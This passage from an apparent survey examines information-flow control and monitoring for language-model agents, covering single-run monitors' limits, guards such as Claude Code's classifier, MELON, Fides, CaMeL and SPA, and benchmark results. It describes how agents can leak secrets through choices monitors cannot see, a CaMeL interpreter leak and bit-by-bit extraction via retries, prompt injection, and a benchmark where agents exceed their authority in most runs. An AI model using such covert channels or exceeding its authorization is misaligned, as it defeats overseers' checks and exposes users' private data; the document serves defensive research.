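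Running a leaky program as two copies changes its behaviour. The low copy of the leaking agent sees an empty payroll file, so it always proposes Tuesday. If the real file lists redundancies, the high copy chooses Thursday and may enter that day in the company's confidential calendar, while the accountant expects a meeting on Tuesday. A system could warn the company when the two copies try to send different emails, but the warning must stay confidential because it depends on the secret.

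A leaky program can get stuck. Suppose it reads a low input only if its secret differs from the default value. The low copy runs with the default value and never reads that input, so the high copy may wait forever for it. The high copy can't read the input itself, because reading may have side effects. For example, a program that asks the user "Are you sure?" should ask only once, so the low copy asks and the high copy reuses the answer. The same rule applies to any operation that both affects the outside world and returns a result, as many of an agent's tool calls do.

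Permitted releases, known as declassification, also need separate treatment. An email meant to state the total wage bill would instead give the total of an empty file. The company could have a trusted program calculate the real total and pass it to the low copy as a low input. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extended the method to declassification.

Randomness creates another difficulty because, if the copies make separate random choices, the email and the confidential calendar may not match even when the original program was secure. Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to supporting nondeterministic programs, but they left the proof as a considerable challenge.

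In their tests with two levels on a dual-core computer, running the copies one after the other took roughly twice as long or longer for most programs but needed little extra memory. Running them in parallel added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs ran faster, because the two copies could wait at the same time.

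The basic method takes much more computation when there are many levels. If a system must keep the data of 20 people separate, an output might depend on the data of any of 2^20, or about a million, combinations of people, and the method runs a copy of the program for each combination. Algehed and Flanagan proved that any method must take time exponential in the number of people if it secures every program, leaves secure programs unchanged and treats the program as a black box, without examining its code.

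### Prescribing the output

The simplest substitute is to decide in advance what the low output must be. Let permitted(σ) be the information in run σ that the accountant is entitled to know, such as the month and the total wages. The company chooses a function f and requires, for every run σ,

low output of σ = f(permitted(σ))

For example, f might put the month and the total into a standard email that always proposes Tuesday. Requiring the email to match f's output is a trace property, because a guard can test each run by calculating f and comparing the result with the email.

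This condition implies noninterference, except for the permitted information. If permitted(σ1) = permitted(σ2), both runs produce the same value of f, so their low outputs are equal. The accountant can't learn anything from the email beyond the permitted information, because anyone with that information could have written it.

This doesn't contradict McLean's proof that noninterference isn't a trace property. In a deterministic system, noninterference requires that some function f describe the low outputs of all the runs, but it doesn't specify which function. If the company chooses f in advance, it can check each run separately, but it must reject harmless agents that follow a different function, such as an agent that always proposes Thursday.

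The method works only if the company chooses f without using the secret, the guard has the correct permitted information, and the output that f prescribes includes everything the accountant can observe, such as when the email arrives.

If the agent writes a different email and the guard blocks it, the missing email could reveal the secret. The guard must therefore send the prescribed email every time, at a time that doesn't depend on the secret, so the company no longer needs a language model to write it.

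If the company instead lets the agent choose from a list of approved emails, each choice can carry information. A choice between two emails is enough to reveal whether there are redundancies, and a choice from 1,000 can carry almost ten bits. To vary the emails without this leak, the guard can choose from the list at random, independently of the payroll file and the agent.

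## 2023–2026: checks that judge an agent's actions one at a time

Companies usually protect language-model agents with a guard that checks each tool call just before it happens and either allows or blocks it. This is simpler than using labels, paired runs or prescribed outputs.

*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson et al., 2023) describes an early guard for AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model browse the web and run code. A second language model scored each proposed action for safety from 0 to 100, and the guard halted the agent if the score fell below a threshold. In a test on logged actions mixed with unsafe or irrelevant ones, the guard flagged 98% of the bad actions, and 82% of its alarms were correct. Although each bad action was only one step long, the share of correct alarms fell to 77% when the researchers stopped showing the guard the agent's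 previous response.

Commercial coding agents now have similar guards. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier evaluates potentially harmful actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, because a file or web page might contain text that manipulates the classifier. It is therefore a single-run monitor with an incomplete record. If the payroll agent emailed a salary, the classifier would receive the email and the earlier command to open the payroll file, but not the file's contents.

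This kind of guard often replaces a person who approves each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Each command was dangerous on its own, so the study doesn't show how well either would handle steps that are harmful only in combination.

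Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version of such a check. Its coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews only actions that would cross that area's boundary. The reviewer approves about 99% of these. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and never reviews what Codex does inside the boundary.

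### Which classical results apply

Schneider's result on safety properties applies to these guards because each of them follows one run and can stop it. With a good enough record of the run, such a guard can enforce a spending limit or forbid emails after the agent reads the payroll file. The results on hyperproperties also apply, so if a rule compares runs, a guard can't establish a violation from the record of one run without other information about the agent.

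McCullough's counterexample is less widely relevant. It shows a different failure from the one Pandey and colleagues describe, although they cite it as the classical form of their own result. McCullough's components, Front and Back, are each secure, and information leaks only when a designer connects them in a loop. An agent that leaks information through its choice of meeting day isn't secure even on its own. Its actions pass the guard's check, but that check doesn't test for noninterference.

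McCullough's result applies when agents and tools exchange messages, because a tool call and its answer form a direct loop. Even if a company proved that its payroll agent and its mail tool each satisfy generalized noninterference (GNI), the two combined might not satisfy it.

The unwinding theorem is more useful for deterministic steps that one system performs in order, but the company has to prove the theorem's conditions in advance because a guard can't test them all during a run.

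### Forecasting what an action will do

Some guards try to predict an action's consequences before allowing it. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. These predictions can help prevent harm that appears later in the same run, such as the loss of a file that the agent will need three steps later.

However, even a perfect forecast describes only one run. For the agent that proposes Thursday whenever the payroll file lists redundancies, the correct forecast would be that the accountant receives an email proposing Thursday, and nothing in that forecast looks wrong.

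Correctly predicting the result of one action also does not keep the rest of the run safe. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, which gave the guard the action's actual result instead of a prediction. On a set of digital office tasks, one agent scored 84.7 out of 100 for keeping within its limits when the guard had actual results, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions and 76.8 without a guard. Violations still occurred later in the runs.

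Zhao and colleagues also replaced the guard's explanations to the agent with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by about 3.5 points, while the task-completion score fell by about 10.5. Some of the benefit of a predictive guard may therefore come from obstructing the agent, regardless of what the guard predicts.

### A policy with five parts

Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorizes into five parts. Their main example is an assistant finding a time for a team meeting next week. The user lets it tell colleagues when the user is free or busy, but not why. The last column illustrates each part with a violation.

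| Part | Requirement | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agent's actions stay within the user's task. | The assistant forwards the calendar to a stranger. |
| Purpose | What the agent discloses depends only on information its purpose covers. | The slot it offers depends on why another slot is busy. |
| Provenance | Outputs don't draw on forbidden sources. | The assistant copies text from an untrusted web page into the invitation. |
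| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both singly and in total. | The assistant reveals a month of free times, a day at a time. |
| Delegation | The agent uses delegated authority only after someone has confirmed it again. | The assistant books a room with a permission that nobody has renewed. |

A guard with suitable records can check four of these parts on a single run, but not the purpose part. One form of the provenance rule requires comparing runs, but a guard can instead enforce a stricter rule by tracking labels.

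Suppose the calendar has one busy slot, and slots 10 and 11 are free. The assistant offers slot 10 if the busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it contains a confidential interview. Both offers are truthful, and the user has permitted both. But a colleague who knows this pattern can infer the interview from an offer of slot 11.

To state the rule exactly, let low(t) be the public inputs in run t, hi(t) the secret information, and obs(t) what the assistant discloses. The function D picks out the secret information that the purpose covers, which here is whether each slot is free. The function α picks out the parts of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. The purpose part requires, for any two runs t and t′ of the agent,

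low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In the example, the request and the free slots are the same in both runs, but the offers differ, so the assistant breaks the rule.

Someone has to choose D and α for each task. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this can take substantial human judgement, and a bad choice changes what counts as a leak.

### Why a monitor of one run misses the leak

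The purpose part is the rule used in the earlier proof that a single-run monitor with no false alarms detects no violations. Any run could be an agent's only run, and an agent with only one run always obeys the rule, so every alarm counts as false. The proof holds for any D and α, however much of the run the monitor records.

Pandey and colleagues also worked out that the rule restricts agents only if two conceivable runs have the same public inputs and the same permitted information but different disclosures. Otherwise, every agent obeys the rule and there is no violation to detect.

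### How strict "no false alarms" is

The proof depends on a very strict standard for false alarms. People would normally call an alarm false if the agent wasn't leaking. When the assistant offers slot 11 because of an interview, it is leaking, so an alarm would normally be correct. That alarm is still false under the theorem's standard, because another assistant that always offers slot 11 could have produced the same run.

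One way to relax this standard is to give the monitor information about the agent. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, studied rules under which each run must have a matching run somewhere in the system. They proved that for many such rules, a monitor with no knowledge of the system can never reach a verdict. Knowing which runs the system can produce may make a verdict possible. Their monitor observes some runs and uses an automatic analysis of the program to reason about the rest. It reports no verdict when that analysis is too imprecise.

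With such knowledge, one observed run could expose the scheduling assistant. The monitor would determine by analysis that the assistant would have offered slot 10 if the busy slot had held an ordinary meeting, and compare that hypothetical run with the observed one. The difficulty is predicting the language model's choices. *PACE* (2026) notes that an analysis of a tool's code may not cover how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

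The other way is to accept some false alarms, as companies already do. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. This guard doesn't meet the theorem's standard, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could detect some purpose leaks. How many it could detect depends on how much evidence one run contains.

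### How much evidence one run contains

A classical bound from statistics gives the limit. Let P0 be the probability distribution of runs from a harmless agent, and P1 the distribution of runs from a leaking one. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a run falls in some set B. It flags a share P1(B) of the leaking runs and passes a share 1 − P0(B) of the harmless ones. The average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy:

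½[P1(B) + 1 − P0(B)] = ½ + ½[P1(B) − P0(B)]

The total-variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P0, P1), is the largest value that P1(B) − P0(B) can take for any set B. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P0, P1)

A monitor reaches this limit if it flags exactly those runs that are more likely to come from the leaking agent. Randomizing the monitor can't raise its accuracy further, because that only averages the results for different sets B. No monitor does better than a coin toss if the distance is 0, while a monitor can be right every time if it is 1.

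Suppose the busy slot holds an interview half the time. A harmless assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between slots 10 and 11, and the leaking assistant follows its usual pattern.

| Busy slot holds | Slot offered | Harmless assistant | Leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary meeting | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| ordinary meeting | 11 | 25% | 0% |
| interview | 10 | 25% | 0% |
| interview | 11 | 25% | 50% |

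If the monitor has both the reason and the slot, its best strategy is to flag the two combinations that fit the pattern. These make up all of the leaking assistant's runs and half of the harmless one's. The distance is ½, so balanced accuracy is at most 75%. If the monitor has only the slot, the limit is 50%, because both assistants offer each slot half the time.

Even the 75% requires false alarms on half of the harmless runs. No combination in the table is more than twice as likely for the leaking assistant as for the harmless one, so the monitor can't flag leaking runs more than twice as often as harmless ones. Its detection rate therefore approaches zero as the permitted false-alarm rate does. For example, if it may flag only 0.4% of harmless runs, it catches at most 0.8% of leaking runs.

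A guard that kept records between runs could do much better, because the harmless assistant would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting the pattern in all twelve runs. But the guard's designer would need to know which pattern to look for.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured language-model monitors against this limit and found that they often fell well short of it.

Pandey and colleagues proved a related result for agents that behave randomly. In their setting, a monitor has a record of the public inputs, the permitted information and the disclosure in one run, but not the hidden reason for the disclosure. Any such record could have come from a harmless agent or a leaking one, so no monitor can classify both correctly. More runs can provide statistical evidence, but never certainty about every agent.

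The formula for the purpose part would also reject the harmless assistant that tosses a coin. So for agents that make random choices, Pandey and colleagues propose a requirement on probabilities like the one described earlier.

### What changes if the right slot is prescribed

The limit on detection also disappears if the company decides in advance which slot the assistant must offer. Suppose the rule is to offer the earliest free slot. If the assistant offers slot 11 while slot 10 is free, a guard can tell from one run that it broke the rule, without knowing why the other slot is busy.

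This is the method of prescribed outputs described earlier, and it is consistent with the theorem. Pandey and colleagues proved that a single-run monitor can enforce the whole policy if the other parts of the policy already fix the disclosure. The guard would still reject some harmless assistants. For example, an assistant that groups meetings to leave the user a free afternoon leaks nothing, because it needs only the free and busy times, but the guard would reject it because it doesn't always offer the earliest slot.

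For companies that don't want to prescribe the output, Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect purpose violations: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline on many comparable cases, or compare runs while it operates. They treat prevention separately. The company could have the assistant write each offer from the free and busy times alone, much as secure multi-execution would. This takes an extra run, and the assistant loses any useful information in the reasons.

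### Nine models as judges

To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example. They wrote ten versions with different slots, hidden reasons and wording, and tried each three times, for 30 trials per model. Each trial contained two runs of three steps: collecting the calendar, combining the entries and sending the offer. The models first judged each step separately.

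| What the models judged | Result in 30 trials each |
|---|---|
| the leaking pair, one step at a time | eight models never blocked a step; Kimi-K2.6 blocked one in 3 trials |
| a harmless pair with the same offer in both runs, one step at a time | seven models never blocked a step; DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 2 trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 1 |
| a forbidden step that forwarded data to an outsider | all nine blocked it in all 30 trials |
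| both runs of the leaking pair together | eight models flagged all 30; Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

The models always blocked the openly forbidden step, so they weren't simply approving everything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked leaking and harmless runs at about the same low rate, so it was probably just a little more cautious than the others. The models didn't overlook anything when they judged single steps, because each step was permissible and the evidence of a leak was in a run they hadn't been shown. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that a model can still miss the leak when it has both runs.

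The experiment is small. It uses ten versions of one example, and the three repetitions of each mainly measure whether a model answers consistently. Pandey and colleagues report no trials in which the models saw two harmless runs together. A model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30, so the results don't show how well the models can distinguish a leak from a harmless difference.

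Such differences are likely in practice. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the example in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, with a guard that checked permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent. The guard approved every step in both runs, even though the assistant offered different slots in each. They note that the difference could come from an attack, an instruction planted in the data or a harmless way of breaking ties.

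Pandey and colleagues also examined six existing approaches to guarding agents, including Fides and CaMeL, and credited each with the strongest monitoring that its published design supports. The best two covered seven of the paper's eight kinds of violation, but none of the six covered the purpose leak. They based this assessment on the designs and didn't run the software.

### A live agent and an audit

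In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues tested a failure that a single-run monitor can catch. The language model Qwen3-30B acted as a calendar agent whose user had limited how much it could disclose in total. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but together they could exceed the limit. The researchers ran the agent 60 times with each of three guards, and did the same with a second model, Gemma-4.

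| Guard | Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit | Gemma-4 exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 runs |
| a check of each action against the user's purpose | 20 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 runs |
| a limit on cumulative disclosure | 0 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 runs |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The cumulative guard prevented every violation and blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs. Its success is unsurprising, because it refused any action that would take the agent past the limit the experiment measured. Pandey and colleagues present the result as a check that the guard works as intended.

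In this failure, permitted releases add up, and the guard could prevent it because someone had set a limit and the guard kept a running total. The result is not evidence that the guard could prevent the purpose leak, which no running total would reveal. The rate of 22 in 60 depends heavily on the model, as Gemma-4's results show.

Pandey and colleagues audited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the purpose leak. They kept the free and busy times fixed, changed only the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 trials. If the model leaked with probability p in each trial, the chance of finding no leak would be (1 − p)^80. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, which they give as the upper limit on the leak rate. A model that leaked once in every 50 trials on average would still pass the audit about 20% of the time.

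In two smaller tests of ten trials each, the model never followed a planted instruction to forward data and never shared more than the user had agreed to. With so few trials, the upper limit on each failure rate is 26%.

Pandey and colleagues' first analysis of the scheduling audit indicated a statistically significant leak. When they read the raw outputs, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasing. They concluded there was no leak, because the policy concerned slots, not phrasing.

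That conclusion depends on the choice of α. If a message's wording varied reliably with the hidden reason, a colleague could learn the reason from it, and an audit that ignored wording would miss the leak.

### Guards that already compare runs

None of the six approaches in the survey compares runs, but some other guards do. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. At each step, the guard runs the agent a second time with the same retrieved data but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt. If both runs produce similar tool calls, those calls probably came from the retrieved data and not from the user, so the guard reports an attack.

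Noninterference requires the output to stay the same when a secret changes, whereas *MELON* raises an alarm when the output stays the same after the user's request changes. A guard would test for the purpose leak by keeping the request the same, replacing the hidden reason and checking whether the offer changed.

*MELON* also addresses two practical problems with comparing runs. The second run may carry out the attacker's task earlier than the first, so the guard stores all the second run's tool calls and compares each new call from the first run with the whole list. It also ignores the agent's prose, which can differ even when both runs make the same call. In a standard test on GPT-4o, the method combined with another defence that adds text to the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, and the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks under attack.

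*AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that replays a step under up to four conditions, combining the original or a neutral request with the original or a cleaned tool result. The replays have no outside effects, so the defence can compare possible actions without, for example, sending an email each time.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed what a task authorizes when nobody is attacking them. In their example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox, because the extra information might improve the draft.

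Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The most capable models exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 57%, though it had leaked nothing in the scheduling audit. A model's compliance with one kind of rule is therefore poor evidence that it will comply with another.

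The agents could usually have avoided the violation. For 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run completed the task without a violation. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest violation rate, exceeding its authority in 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks.

Cao and colleagues call the benchmark an "opportunity-conditioned stress test". Every task contained a shortcut, and the automatic screening accepted a task only if agents had taken a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. The benchmark's figures therefore don't estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

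The violations are also simpler than the purpose leak. Cao and colleagues count a run as a violation if any single action crosses the boundary, so a per-action check could block that action if it had the right list of forbidden calls. Writing the list is difficult because the boundary changes with each task and depends partly on unwritten professional norms. Earlier steps still matter because each shortcut follows a permitted call, whose result makes the unauthorized step look natural.

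*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case that such a list wouldn't catch. In an experiment with competing agents, a monitor that checked delegated authority missed harm done through an authorized action.

Cao and colleagues also tried a framework in which agents plan their steps before carrying them out. For one model, the share of runs with a violation fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without a violation, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

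## 2023–2026: agent systems that carry labels and history between actions

Agent designers have tried two ways of recording earlier steps: labels that travel with each piece of data, and summaries of what the agent has done so far.

### How a label follows the payroll file

In an ordinary program, a tracker can work out which inputs went into each value. With a language model, nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context affected the answer. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore start from a cautious rule. The whole context gets the highest label of any message in it, and everything the model writes gets the label of the context. The payroll agent's run then looks like this:

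| Step | Context label afterwards | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request arrives. | low | – |
| The agent reads the payroll file. | high | allow |
| The agent writes the summary to the shared folder. | high | allow, and mark the summary high |
| The agent emails the accountant. | high | refuse |

The guard blocks the email because the text came from a high context and the accountant may see only low information. It doesn't search for salaries, so rewording the figures makes no difference. It also blocks an email that only proposes Thursday, because the model generated that word with the payroll file in its context.

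Costa and colleagues also label data as trusted or untrusted. One untrusted web page makes the whole context untrusted, and the guard blocks consequential actions such as payments. A prompt injection may still influence the model, but it can't trigger a payment.

The drawback is that the label never becomes less restrictive, a problem researchers call label creep. After reading the payroll file, the agent can't even tell the accountant that the summary will be late.

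In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without using a language model. They divided random tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and counted the calls that introduced a high label or ran with one. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator instead of directly between agents raised the share of such calls by about five percentage points. Using more agents slowed the spread, but the number of channels to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that designers also need ways to lower labels.

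### Keeping the context low

One remedy is to keep the secret out of the planning model's context. Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, can store the payroll file's contents in a hidden variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to a tool, which receives the contents with their high label.

If the contents need interpreting, the planning model can call a second, isolated model to do it. This follows the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The isolated model reads the payroll file but can't call tools, and its summary goes into another hidden variable. The agent can save the summary in the shared folder but can't email it. It can still email the accountant about a delay, because the main context is still labeled low.

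This works as long as the agent's next step doesn't depend on the hidden contents. If it does, the planning model needs some information about them. Fides lets the planning model query the isolated model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and adds the type to the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

Limiting each answer to yes or no is a reasonable defence against prompt injection, since an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. It protects secrets much less well. In the payroll office, the answer to "Does the file list redundancies?" is the whole secret, and an agent that can ask fourteen yes-or-no questions can find a salary.

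Another remedy is to let a judge lower the label. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the judge is a separate model call that receives the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This check could allow the email about the delay, but it could also allow an email proposing Thursday, because that proposal has no obvious connection with redundancy payments.

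*GIF* (2026) instead describes a way to measure how strongly each part of the context affects the model's output. If the measured flow from the payroll file is zero, the email can keep a low label. This guarantee covers only contexts close to the actual one, whereas noninterference compares payroll files that may differ greatly.

### Why Fides allows implicit flows

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run on everything the tools store. Explicit secrecy requires that if two stores, d1 and d2, look the same to the low observer, then g(d1) and g(d2) also look the same to that observer.

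The definition applies the same tool calls to both stores, so it doesn't cover cases where a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls. Suppose the payroll agent has two tools that take no arguments. Each sends the accountant a standard email, one proposing Tuesday and the other Thursday. Each tool has the same effect whatever the payroll file contains, so an agent that chooses between them based on the file satisfies explicit secrecy but still leaks the secret. The confidentiality policy in Fides checks the labels of a tool's arguments, and these tools take no arguments.

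The formal definition is narrower than the label check. It treats the conversation, including earlier tool results, as a fixed part of the program. If the model copies a salary from its context into an email, the salary therefore counts as a constant, and the email satisfies the definition. The guard would still block the email because of the context's label.

Costa and colleagues chose this property over noninterference, which they argue would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects after one that reads a secret. The theorem also assumes a deterministic language model and doesn't cover timing.

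### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the dual-LLM pattern to programs. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted data is read. An interpreter runs the program, and an isolated model handles any untrusted text. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy uses these records.

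Debenedetti and colleagues left a formal proof to later work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examined the interpreter and found leaks. One comes from the problem of the branch not taken, which affects label tracking in ordinary programs. Their example concerns a bank balance, but the same pattern works in the payroll office:

    notify := true
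    quiet := true
    if redundancies then quiet := false
    if quiet then notify := false
    if notify then send "Please call us"

If the file lists redundancies, `quiet` becomes false and is labelled high. The program then skips the fourth line, so `notify` stays true and labelled low, and the email goes out. If the file lists no redundancies, `notify` becomes false and no email goes out. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that runs, so it misses the flow from the file to the email.

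The second leak is outside the interpreter. If a policy blocks the program, an ordinary Python loop tries again without keeping the labels from the previous attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can influence repeated attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed for agents that keep data between requests. For each request, a model writes one plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. A checker then follows the labels through every step before any tool runs, which avoids the problem of the untaken branch.

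If a condition depends on high data, the checker treats every step in both branches as high, so it would reject a plan that emails Thursday if there are redundancies and Tuesday otherwise. The rejection reveals nothing about this month's file, because the agent hasn't opened it yet.

SPA also handles the case where the agent writes a summary on Monday and tries to email it on Tuesday. SPA stores the summary with its high label. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored item, such as its format and purpose. If the new plan retrieves the summary, the label comes back with it, and the checker rejects the email to the accountant.

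The main text of *SPA* gives no noninterference theorem, and at least one kind of leak remains. SPA abandons a request if a step fails while running, so a secret can still affect whether a later public email goes out.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues also designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved noninterference for it. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can fork the conversation, let the model read the payroll file in the copy, and then discard the copy. The answer is labelled high, while the main conversation stays low. The ban on public actions after reading a secret therefore applies only to actions that the secret could have influenced.

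If the program uses that answer to choose a day, everything it does as a result is also high, so a tool that requires low data will refuse to send the email. The program also stops before adding a message to a low conversation from inside a high branch. This closes the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Code that the model writes runs at the label of the conversation that produced it.

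The theorem has to allow for randomness and for programs that never finish. Take two starting points that look the same to the low observer, and let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that each run finishes with the low result x. If a run may never finish, its probabilities add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that some function ω satisfies

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, and Σ ω(x) ≤ 1

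In other words, if we take the larger of the two probabilities for each result, these must add up to at most 1.

| Agent | File lists redundancies | File lists none | Sum of the larger probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaking | Thursday 100% | Tuesday 100% | 200% |
| coin-tossing | Tuesday 50%, Thursday 50% | Tuesday 50%, Thursday 50% | 100% |
| sometimes stuck | Tuesday 50%, no result 50% | Tuesday 50%, Thursday 50% | 100% |

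The theorem rules out the leaking agent and allows the other two. The agent that sometimes gets stuck also leaks, since an accountant who never gets a proposal can infer that there are redundancies. Garby and colleagues proved that the statistical distance between the two runs' distributions of results is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 25% here. If both runs always finish, the distributions must be identical.

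The proof constructs ω by running the program under modified rules, which skip any computation once its label turns high and use a dummy value instead. These rules give each low result at least as much probability as the original rules do, because a skipped computation can't get stuck. They also give the same answer for both starting points, because they never use high data. The total probability is at most 1, so the modified run supplies the ω the theorem needs.

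A second theorem shows that endorsement (deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted) can't be used to leak secrets, provided that the labels for trust and secrecy are independent.

Garby and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, along with a proof that their interpreter follows the language's rules. The interpreter they verified is the same program that calls the language model. The theorems assume nothing about how well the model behaves, so they hold even if an attacker controls its answers. The proof that links the interpreter to the probabilities does assume that each answer is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation.

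The guarantee depends on people labelling the data correctly and putting the right checks in the tools. It also treats the tools and their data as part of the program and compares only final results. A real agent that sends emails as it works could reveal more through where it stops, as the counting program does.

For secrets, Costa and colleagues claim only that Fides provides explicit secrecy. Garby and colleagues credit Fides with a noninterference theorem in their introduction, but note this limit later in the same paper.

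### Applying an existing language's guarantees

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) offers a more general guarantee. In their system, Elba, the model must write programs in Haskell, whose types can restrict what a program does. The developer also writes the surrounding code in Haskell, including the loop that retries failed attempts, so any property that the language enforces for every program it accepts holds for the whole system. That would rule out a gap like the one around CaMeL's interpreter.

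Types can also enforce properties other than secrecy. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries that came from a particular database. Only the database tool can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and the writing tool accepts nothing else. If a program tries to write an invented entry, Haskell rejects the program before it runs.

Elba tracks information flow with an existing Haskell library, which keeps a single label that rises as the program reads data, much like the context label in Fides. The strength of the guarantee depends on what researchers have proved about the library.

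### What the checks cost

Most of these designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses prompt injection attacks and has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed with the label checks off and on. A "plain agent" tracks a context label but has no hidden variables. Randori is the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda.

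| Design | Guarantee for secrets | Checks off | Checks on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | explicit secrecy | 84% | 42% | average of four settings, GPT-4o |
| Fides | explicit secrecy | 61% | 50% | average of four settings, GPT-4o |
| CaMeL | none proved | 67% | 38% | banking, GPT-5.2 |
| SPA | rules checked in advance, no theorem | 53% | 29% | four settings, GPT-5.4-nano |
| Randori | noninterference, except for termination | – | 75% | banking, GPT-5.2 |
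| Elba | depends on the library | 71% | 48% | Slack under attack, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the tasks, models and policies differ. The banking results also come from only 16 tasks, each run three times, and their margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more.

Hidden variables reduced the number of tasks Fides failed because of the checks, but they also caused failures of their own. With the checks off, Fides completed fewer tasks than the plain agent because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the variables better, and with it Fides came within about six points of the plain agent when neither used checks.

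Randori's high score depends partly on endorsement. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it, which no strict policy would allow. Randori's planning model is allowed to endorse such data in advance. When Garby and colleagues removed this permission, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow.

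These figures are little help in estimating how many tasks an agent would lose by protecting secrets. Costa and colleagues created hidden variables only for untrusted data, and Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's lost tasks to rules about trust. An office that mainly wanted to keep its payroll file secret might lose more tasks or fewer.

The benchmark also barely tests the label checks when an agent plans in advance. Only 0.4% of attacks succeeded against SPA with the checks off, and none with them on. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack that Garby and colleagues counted, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. The benchmark tests attacks across several requests even less well. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read stored data directly, which SPA normally prevents, the success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

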